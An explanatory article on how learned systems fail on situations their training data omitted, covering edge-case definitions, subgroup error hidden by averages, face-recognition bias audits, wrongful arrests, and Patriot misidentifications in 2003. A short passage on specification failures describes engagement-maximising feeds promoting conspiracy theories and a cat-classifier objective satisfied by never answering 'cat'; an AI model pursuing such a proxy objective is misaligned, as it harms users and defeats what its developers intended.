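# Why learned systems fail on situations their training data left out

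## What does it mean to specify behaviour by example, and what is an edge case?

A learned system is a computer program whose responses come from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Developers collect inputs such as photographs or recordings of driving, usually label each one with the answer they want, and run a training procedure that finds a mathematical function reproducing those answers. Spam filters, face analysis software, medical image readers and driverless cars all rely on such functions. The method works well where examples are plentiful, but it is less reliable, and sometimes fails badly, in situations that the examples left out or barely covered. Engineers call many of these situations edge cases, a name that has caused some confusion because many of them are ordinary events.

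### Rules and examples

Suppose a delivery robot has one written rule for braking: stop if an object is within five metres. Because the whole rule is written down, people can question it before the robot moves. Five metres may be too short at speed, and it is unclear whether a drifting plastic bag counts as an object. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Kroll and Berzins (2022) call this kind of specification deductive. Engineers state what the program must do, then verify the real system by comparing it with that statement.

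Instead of writing a rule, the developers could train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case "brake" and "carry on". They would gather 100,000 camera images and have people label each one, but nobody would write down what makes an image a braking image. Kroll and Berzins call this kind of specification inductive. The developers define the behaviour by choosing a data set and a training objective. The simplest objective is to make as few errors as possible on the data. Kroll and Berzins also ask what the system can be verified against without an explicit specification.

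Why give up a readable rule? Usually because nobody can write it. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, borrow a notation from software engineering to make the point:

$$E, S \vdash R$$

If the environment behaves as described in $E$, and the machine meets its specification $S$, then the requirement $R$ holds. In conventional software, a good domain expert can in principle supply a correct $E$, so a failure is somebody's mistake. Lavazza and Morasca give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose loss they attribute to an inadequate description of its possible horizontal speeds. Physicians cannot supply such a description for tumour scans. If they could state the full relation between the look of a scan and the nature of a tumour, a programmer could type it in and nobody would need a learned model. Instead of $E$, the developers have a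 set of recorded cases, $D_E$, which is a small part of $D_{tot}$, everything the environment could produce. Lavazza and Morasca therefore consider some failures intrinsic to the method.

A gap in the examples doesn't always produce a failure. Lavazza and Morasca expect a useful model to behave acceptably on far more inputs than those it was built from, and a program that could handle only its own examples would be little more than a lookup table. But the examples don't determine how the system behaves on other inputs, because many different rules can fit the same data.

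### What training does

The examples from which the system learns make up the training data, or training set. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradual adjustment. The model contains a large set of numbers, its parameters. An objective function takes a high value when the model does badly and a low value when it does well, and the training procedure keeps changing the parameters so as to bring that value down. In its plainest form, which Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, call by its usual name of empirical risk minimisation, the procedure looks for the function $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

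$$\hat{f} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate.

Suppose that 40 of the robot's 100,000 images show a person lying in the road. A function that gets all 40 wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.04%. An adjustment that corrects those 40 images but causes errors on 41 images of parked bicycles makes the average worse, so the procedure doesn't select for it. The average counts every mistake equally, even though one kind could kill somebody. Developers can give more weight to dangerous mistakes, but only for situations they have thought of.

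Rudner and Toner describe the objective as a proxy. The developers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but they ask for one that misclassifies the fewest images in a given set of training pairs. The quality of the proxy depends on how well that set represents images in general.

Developers check this with a test set, which is data they keep out of training. A test set can reveal that a function has memorised its examples, but it is much worse at revealing omissions. It normally comes from the same collection as the training set, so it has the same distribution, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. If nobody drove the camera car in the rain, the test set has no rain in it either. Kroll and Berzins warn that even tests on held-out data give at best an optimistic estimate of how a system will do in new situations.

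### What counts as an edge case

The term "edge case" has no agreed definition. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), a British standards vocabulary entry, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, such as very low visibility, and reserves "corner case" for a combination of such values. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) surveyed the driving literature in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no unified definition, and settled on a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention. "Rare" here still means often enough to be a problem once a full fleet is on the road. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared in cities because they were novel, even though they soon stopped being rare.

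These definitions look mainly at the world. Another approach looks at the data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, count an input $\tilde{x}$ with label $\tilde{y}$ as a corner case exactly when the training data give it a probability near zero:

$$P_{D_O}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$$

where $D_O$ is the set of examples seen in training. Two different things can bring this about. An unfamiliar object can turn up in a familiar scene, or a familiar scene can look different throughout, as a street does in fog. Their best argument for the change of approach is the traffic jam. An earlier taxonomy lists it as an anomaly, yet the cars that BMW and Daimler sell with "Level 3" automation, which drive themselves under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams. For those cars a jam is the normal case. Conversely,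 a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van is dangerous and difficult but may be well covered in the data.

By this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training data includes examples of it. The system may still handle fog incorrectly, though, because retraining does not always work.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, reaches a similar view from practice. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he treats anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it as an edge case, even if it is objectively common. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, a common sight in rain and construction zones, apparently because its training had included neither.

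Koopman goes further and holds that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an encounter with an edge case. That seems too strong. If every error is an edge case by definition, then saying that a vehicle failed because it met an edge case explains nothing, and no investigation could show that a vehicle had erred on something its developers had covered thoroughly. An edge case is better defined as a situation within the system's intended use that its developers did not provide for. As in Koopman's account, it need not be rare in the world. A photograph of a cat is not an edge case for a tumour classifier, because nobody intended the classifier for cats.

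Data can fall short of the world in more than one way. A missing case is a kind of situation with no training examples at all. An under-represented case has far fewer examples than its frequency or importance in use calls for, and an over-represented case has far more than its frequency calls for. Koopman illustrates gaps in the data with road surfaces, and some invented figures make the differences concrete. Suppose developers collect their driving data in a dry season and then sell the car in a wetter region:

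| Road surface | Share of training data | Share in use | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 50% | Over-represented |
| Wet | 5% | 30% | Under-represented |
| Damp, after rain | 0% | 19% | Missing |
| Icy | 0% | 1% | Missing |

The data contain no examples of damp or icy roads, though a driver in that region meets damp roads nineteen times as often as icy ones. Koopman notes that a system without examples of damp roads may arbitrarily treat them as fully dry or fully wet. Icy roads are very different from anything in the data, so the system has no basis for a response.

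The definition needs to include importance because matching the world's proportions isn't always enough. Kroll and Berzins describe a naval surveillance system that looks for periscopes, whose data will contain vastly more images of empty sea. Even if the data matched the real proportions exactly, periscopes could still be under-represented, because the system was built to find them.

### How an average hides a subgroup

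Developers usually report one number for a system's accuracy. To see what it can conceal, divide the inputs into subgroups, each a part of the inputs that share some feature. Rolf and colleagues write the average error as a weighted sum:

$$\text{average error} = \sum_{g} (\text{share of subgroup } g) \times (\text{error on subgroup } g)$$

Let 95% of inputs belong to a large subgroup on which the system errs 1% of the time, and 5% to a small one on which it errs 30% of the time. Then

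$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.0095 + 0.0150 = 0.0245$$

The system gets 245 of 10,000 inputs wrong, so the developers can truthfully report an accuracy of 97.55%. But 150 of those errors come from the 500 inputs in the small subgroup. Kroll and Berzins describe the same pattern in a program that identifies aircraft parts, most of which come from aeroplanes. The program could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well overall. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 made the pattern famous in face analysis.

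The average can also improve while the small subgroup does worse. The large subgroup makes up 95% of cases and the small one 5%, so one percentage point of error on the large subgroup affects the average as much as nineteen points on the small one. Suppose a new version of the system makes no errors on the large subgroup and errs 48% of the time on the small one. Its average error is 2.40%, which is an improvement by the usual measure.

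If the test set omits the small subgroup entirely, which is the worst flaw in the data, the subgroup's share in the sum is zero. The reported accuracy then rises to 99%, the best score, whatever the system does to the people or objects that the testers left out.

The shares in the formula describe a particular mix of inputs, and that mix can change after testing. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) describes this change for two groups, on the assumption that the inputs within each group stay the same and only the groups' proportions differ between training and use. If the small subgroup's share rises from 5% to 20% and the system stays the same, the average error rises from 2.45% to 6.8%. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a targeting system that its developers test on land in a temperate zone, where dust clouds are rare, and that a navy then uses near deserts.

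The car from the table has both problems. Suppose it misjudges 1% of dry stretches, 6% of wet ones, 30% of damp ones and 80% of icy ones. A test set drawn from the original data contains only dry and wet roads, and gives an average error of 1.25%. On the road, the average error is 8.8%. Damp surfaces account for 5.7 of those 8.8 points, far more than icy ones. The average counts a mistake on ice the same as a mistake on a damp surface, although the mistake on ice may well do more harm.

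An obvious response is to also report the worst-group error, which is the error rate on the subgroup where the system does worst (30% in the two-group example). This helps a great deal if somebody has thought of the subgroup. Data do not come with a natural division into groups, as Kroll and Berzins stress, so choosing which groups to check takes knowledge of the field where people will use the system.

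### Robustness and specification

If a system fails on an input that its training data left out, did it malfunction, or did its developers ask for the wrong thing? Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put these in separate categories. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues an objective subtly different from the one its designer intended. (Their remaining category, assurance, covers systems that people cannot adequately monitor or control.)

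There are clear examples of both. Arnold and Toner imagine a chemical plant where a windstorm disrupts the sensors and the control program keeps reading "safe". The program's aim is sound, but its inputs are bad. For specification, they point to social media feeds, where programs that maximise engagement promote conspiracy theories to ordinary users on ordinary days. Their example of a training rule happens to show how easily an objective can go wrong. For a program that finds cats in photographs, they suggest minimising the number of photos incorrectly labelled "cat", but read literally, this rule is perfectly satisfied by a program that never answers "cat".

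Failures caused by missing cases are harder to classify. Arnold and Toner describe a fictional smartphone app that screens for skin cancer. Its developers trained and field-tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, and when millions of Americans download it, it misses cancers on dark skin. Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure due to distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use. But dark skin is not an abnormal input in the United States, any developer could have foreseen it, and the program did not malfunction. The developers wanted a program that detects cancer in its users, but they specified one that makes few errors on a set of mostly northern European photographs. This fits Arnold and Toner's definition of a specification failure, a divergence between the intended objective and the actual one.

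Rudner and Toner's companion brief puts a similar case in the other category. Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on the résumés of people it had hired, and the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner treat this as misspecification, because finding candidates similar to past hires is not the same goal as finding strong candidates. In both cases, the choice of examples determined the system's goal.

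The two failures still need different fixes. The labels in the skin cancer data could all be correct, and adding correctly labelled photographs of darker skin would fill the gap. Adding more résumés from past hires would only have repeated Amazon's mistake, because the label itself stood for the wrong thing. A missing case is therefore a particular kind of specification failure, in which the existing examples are correct but some situations have none. It shows up as a robustness failure because the gap goes unnoticed until the system receives an input from one of those situations.

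Every learned system has to extrapolate and no set of examples covers everything, so calling every gap in the data a failure of specification would stretch the term too far. The windstorm belongs under robustness, because no one would say that the plant's engineers had wanted a different response to broken sensors and merely neglected to ask for it. The damp road does count as a failure of specification, since the developers would have had a view on how fast the car should go there and never put it into the data.

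## Why did face analysis software fail more often on darker skin?

Face analysis is probably the best-known example of an average error rate hiding a higher rate for a subgroup. Testers have found unequal error rates between groups both in classifiers, which label a face, for example as male or female, and in recognition programs, which estimate whether two photographs show the same person. The groups with the highest error rates are not always the same, and missing training examples explain some of the gaps much better than others.

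### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label the face in a photograph "female" or "male". They did not test whether the products could identify the person.

Two of the photo sets that researchers were using to measure face software contained mostly people with lighter skin. One of these, IJB-A, came from the US government in 2015. Its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin. In the other, Adience, 86.2% of the 2,194 people had lighter skin. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

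Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type instead of race because people who share a racial label can have very different skin, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which runs from Type I (lightest) to Type VI (darkest). They counted Types I to III as lighter and Types IV to VI as darker. The scale makes fewer distinctions among darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. With only two groups, though, a label that is off by one type usually leaves the person in the same group.

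They then built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women hold an unusually large share of the seats in these parliaments, and the countries' populations fall towards opposite ends of the skin-type scale. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The set contained 681 lighter-skinned and 589 darker-skinned people, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it. The photographs were easy to analyse because the subjects were cooperative and faced the camera, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on ordinary photographs.

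They ran the test in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of faces in each group that each product labelled wrongly:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women appeared in about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product. An error rate of 34.7% is not very far from the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

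The software's error rates depended on sex as well as skin type. All three products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women, but Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. An audit that had looked only at skin type, or only at sex, would have understated the problem.

### What could explain the gap

The usual explanation is that the vendors trained their products on too few darker-skinned women, but *Gender Shades* contains no direct evidence of this. The figures of 79.6% and 86.2% describe data sets used to test software, though writers often quote them as if they described training data. The three companies did not say in their documentation what they had trained on. A developer who relied on the lopsided test sets would have had little chance of noticing the errors.

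Camera settings are another possible cause. Manufacturers often tune the defaults to expose lighter skin well, so photographs of darker skin can be underexposed and carry less information about the face. A program might then fail on darker faces even if it had trained on many of them. Resolution could also have contributed, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones.

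Differences between national photographers explain little of the gap in error rates, because the gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru tested the South African portraits alone. Those portraits had high resolution and the most consistent lighting, and they included people of both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No product mislabelled any of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 of them, so a true error rate of up to roughly one in ten could have produced no errors by chance, but that is still well below 24%.

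They took this as a sign that the camera was not the cause either. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because the same camera in the same room can still record a darker face with less detail. The products labelled darker-skinned men well, and the same photographers took their pictures, but this doesn't rule out the camera. A program that tends to answer "male" whenever it has little information will still label a poor photograph of a man correctly.

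The products mislabelled women as men more often than the reverse. Face++ labelled 21.3% of all women as men and only 0.7% of men as women. A program of this type computes a score and compares it with a cut-off, which the vendors had set and customers couldn't change. A different cut-off would have produced fewer errors on women and more on men, so the 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with training data. The cut-off can't fully explain that rate, however, because the same one applied to lighter-skinned women, whose error rate was 6.0%.

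Buolamwini and Gebru also warned that skin colour might be a proxy for something else, such as facial geometry or how people present themselves as men or women. The failures would then still come from missing examples, but different ones. If the training data lacked women with very short hair, for instance, adding photographs of dark-skinned women with long hair would not have fixed the problem.

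The cleanest test would be to train the same program twice, once on an unbalanced set of photographs and once on a balanced set, and compare the errors. Outside auditors can't do that if they can only submit photographs to a finished product. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is still a likely cause of the errors in the three 2017 products, but the audit did not establish it.

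### How software matches identities

Many people have cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against police face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, because the audit did not test recognition programs, which work differently from the programs it tested. Their study, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured recognition directly.

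A recognition program does not sort faces into categories. A neural network, a kind of learned function, turns each face into a list of numbers, and a further step compares two lists and produces a similarity score $s$. Somebody has to choose a threshold $T$, and the program reports a match when $s \geq T$. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. The rates are

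$$\text{FMR}(T) = \text{share of different-person pairs with } s \geq T$$

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \text{share of same-person pairs with } s < T$$

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Nearly all operators use one threshold for everybody, so if a program consistently gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group will get more false matches.

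How much this matters depends on the use. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored photograph, and a false non-match means trying again. Police usually compare a photograph of an unknown suspect, called the probe, with every photograph in a database. If the database holds $N$ photographs of other people and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

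If the false match rate is 3 in 100,000, a search of 1,000 photographs has about a 3% chance of a false match. If the rate is ten times higher for one group, a search among 1,000 members of that group has about a 26% chance. These are rough estimates, since some search programs don't simply repeat the same comparison for each photograph.

### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

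On the good-quality immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as common among women as among men. One program's false match rate was 0.000046 when it compared Polish people of the same sex and about fifty times as high, 0.0024, for Vietnamese people.

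Dark skin can't explain that pattern, because many East Asian people have light skin. Grother and colleagues also didn't try to relate errors to skin tone. They had records of race for the mugshots and country of birth for the other photographs, so their results are for those groups rather than the Fitzpatrick skin types used in *Gender Shades*.

Differences in photo quality explain some of the false non-matches. On mugshots, which police take in a standard way, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate of any group, though Grother and colleagues caution that this could reflect how much time had passed between the photographs. On the hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. But the large gaps in false matches appeared even in high-quality portraits, so better cameras would not have removed them.

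The most useful evidence about training data came from programs developed in East Asia. Several from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, and Toshiba's, from Japan, showed the same tendency. All the programs processed the same photographs of the same people, so neither the camera nor any inherent difficulty in telling those faces apart can explain the reversal. The developers must have done something differently, and the most obvious possibility is that they trained on more East Asian faces.

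This is good evidence, though indirect. Grother and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they used a developer's location as a stand-in for the people in it, and they did not try to establish causes. A developer in China probably also tests on local faces, and may notice and correct errors that a developer elsewhere would miss. The comparison does not separate the effect of this testing from the effect of the training data. Still, it supports the data explanation more than anything in *Gender Shades* does.

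The gaps were avoidable. Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for some database-search programs, including ones from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba. Other programs gave more false positives for African American women when searching FBI mugshots. According to NIST's announcement, which Price (2019) reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, the programs with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association stresses this result in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* to counter the claim that the technology is inherently biased. The association represents companies that sell these products, but NIST's data support it on this point. The data don't show whether any particular police force uses one of the better programs.

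NIST still runs the tests and publishes a table of results on its page *FRTE Demographics*. The table, last updated on 5 March 2025, compares each program's highest false match rate with its lowest across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. The threshold is set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Developers now have a public score for their worst group as well as for overall accuracy. In 2019 Grother and colleagues noted that vendors entering the tests had a prime incentive to reduce false non-matches overall. A vendor could do that without closing any gap in false matches.

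NIST currently attributes some false non-matches to poor lighting or exposure in photos of dark-skinned people, and to overexposure in photos of fair-skinned people. It attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and names under-representation in the training data as one possible reason a program gives higher scores to one group.

### Police searches in the United Kingdom

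A British test shows how much of the difference affects the public at each threshold. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory evaluated the Cognitec program that UK police use to search the Police National Database. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies and some from the police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity.

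When the database contained the volunteer and the testers set no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers then ran searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed from the database, so that any result above the threshold was a false positive:

| Threshold | Right person found, when present | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
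|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is more than a hundred times the rate for white people, but that ratio isn't very informative because the white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false positive. As the threshold falls to 0.70, the ratio drops to about four, while the gap grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the program misses some groups more often than others. It found 87% of the Black volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 98% of the Asian ones.

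The problem again varied among Black people. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, whose rate was below the 5.3% for Asian men. The choice of threshold changes how many people the difference in scores affects, but something else caused that difference, and the laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data.

The operational database is also far larger than the test one, with more than 19 million custody photographs according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A larger database generally offers more chances of a false match at a given threshold, so the percentages in the table cannot be applied directly to police work.

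Police disagreed about which threshold to use. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

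The two percentages count all possible matches, right or wrong, so that fall doesn't show how many correct matches were lost. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct results by only about seven percentage points. Police probe photographs are often worse, so the higher threshold may have excluded more true matches. But many of the lost leads may have been false.

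The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", to be tested in early 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), complained that nobody had told it about the bias before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. An earlier update gives a reason to wait for results on the new algorithm. Wilding and Boffey note that the 2021 update increased correct matches sevenfold in Home Office tests, but false positives remained higher for women and performance still varied by race.

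In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published its own review. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found officers uploading photographs that were blurred or showed several faces, and some investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence.

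### Wrongful arrests

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if police act on it. By April 2026, US police were publicly known to have wrongfully arrested fourteen people after relying on incorrect face recognition results, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland. The fourteenth was Kimberlee Williams. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, a search flagged her as a possible match for a bank fraud suspect on security footage from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her in Oklahoma in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail.

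Her case involved both a software error and a police failure. In a letter to the police in Montgomery County, Maryland, the ACLU (2026) argued that a search result followed only by an officer's visual comparison can never justify an arrest. This is a good argument because the program has already searched a large database for the face most like the suspect's. An officer who agrees that the two look alike is largely repeating that comparison and learns little about whether they are the same person.

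Eastern Eye reported a similar British case in *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary 100 miles away after the Cognitec program matched him to security footage. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest, saying officers had made their own visual assessment. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

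Police sometimes use no threshold in these searches, so the program returns a fixed number of the closest faces. If the suspect isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong. Grother and colleagues point out that without a threshold, differences in false positive rates don't matter, because every search returns candidates and the outcome depends on the people who review the list. They add that human reviewers often do this poorly and that their accuracy also varies with race and sex.

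In other cases the software may have made no error. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested a supermarket assistant manager for soliciting a child online. The Florida Trib, in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), found that another man had taken his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. The face recognition search correctly identified the man in the photographs, but the police didn't establish who had sent them. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the search system used algorithms from Idemia, one of the developers for which NIST had found no detectable gap in false positives.

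The case of Angela Lipps is less clear. Police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, and she remained in custody until 24 December. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, in Biometric Update, describes the result from Clearview AI's program as a false match. But Origo, citing ABC News, reported in *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) that police had searched only the photograph on a fake identity card that the thief used, and wrongly believed that the program had also analysed the bank's footage. Fargo's former police chief acknowledged that a person's photograph can appear on a fake card that the person never used. The police were wrong to conclude that Lipps was the thief, but the program was wrong only if the photograph on the card showed somebody else.

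Fourteen cases are too few to show how far unequal error rates contribute to wrongful arrests, and nobody knows how many cases never became public. Most of the people in the known US cases are Black, as one would expect from the higher false match rates. But Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments which found that police were also more likely to run face searches on African Americans. More searches would produce more wrongful arrests even if the program were equally accurate for every group. The National Physical Laboratory similarly found in simulations that the mix of people police search for could affect who appears in the results more than the program's bias did.

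Better training data could reduce false matches like the ones that led police to Williams and Choudhury, but it would not have helped the man in Jacksonville. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes a 2024 legal settlement in Detroit that requires police to have evidence independent of the match before they obtain a warrant. That requirement would probably have protected all three.

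## Have air-defence systems mistaken aircraft they were not designed around?

People often explain missing training data with the example of a missile-defence system that learns to recognise aircraft from examples of military planes, then mistakes an airliner for an enemy jet. No accident of exactly this kind seems to be publicly known. Military crews have shot down an airliner and several friendly jets by mistake, and the US Air Force has described a learned target recogniser that failed badly on an unfamiliar view. But there is no public evidence that a learned classifier contributed to any of the shootdowns described here, and most of the aircraft were types the forces involved knew well.

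### How the imagined classifier would fail

The failure in the example is easy to reproduce on paper. Many classifiers compute a score $z_k$ for each category they have, then convert the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only categories are the F-14 fighter, the MiG-29 fighter and the Su-24 bomber, and an airliner gets scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The shares are then 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The first share only compares the F-14 with the other two aircraft on the list, but an operator might misread it as the chance that the aircraft is an F-14. Adding an "other" category would help only if the developers also found enough examples of other aircraft to train it.

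The example leaves out most of the evidence an air-defence crew can use, including an aircraft's speed, height and course, whether it is following a civil air route, and whether it answers a coded radio query. That evidence played a large part in the real accidents.

### The Air Force target recogniser and the tank story

The closest documented case with a learned system involved pictures of missiles, and no weapons were fired. In December 2021, Patrick Tucker of the news site Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. The program had learned from views of a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which captured several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence was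 about 90%.

The false confidence is arguably worse than the low accuracy. If the program reports 100 targets at 90% confidence, an officer will expect about 10 mistakes, but at 25% accuracy there will be 75. Low confidence scores would at least give the officer a reason to look again.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and he may well have been right, since this is a clear case of distribution shift. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show how much the angle alone mattered. The figures are also a general's spoken estimate, not a published test result.

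In a much older story often told alongside cases like this one, Army researchers supposedly trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs held back for testing, then failed on a new batch. Someone noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

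The story is probably apocryphal. The weather, the decade and the nationality of the tanks change from one telling to the next, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions, found no original report of the experiment. The mistake is possible, because test photographs from the same collection would have had the same gap, but without a traceable experiment the story can only illustrate it.

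### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

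Three "friendly fire" incidents followed within about ten days. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, who mistook the battery for an enemy one, destroyed it with a missile. About a week after that, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot.

The Patriot software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry found the criteria for this class too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

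Engineers had programmed these criteria, so the fault did not come from a gap in training data. As with the delivery robot's braking rule, people could check the criteria for mistakes in advance. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of software in military accidents, cites the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. But nobody had corrected the fault or told operators about it in training.

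The loss of the F/A-18, which Patriot classed as a ballistic missile, was harder to foresee. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, which Ding calls "ghost tracks". The problem depended on how the Army had arranged its batteries, so tests of a single battery would probably have missed it.

Identification friend or foe should also have protected friendly aircraft. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, and a correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer doesn't show that it is hostile, because the equipment at either end may be faulty. The Defense Science Board found that the version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

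A battery also could not easily check with anyone else. The Army, Air Force and Navy all had radars covering the same airspace, but their systems often could not exchange tracks or identify which tracks belonged to the same aircraft. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

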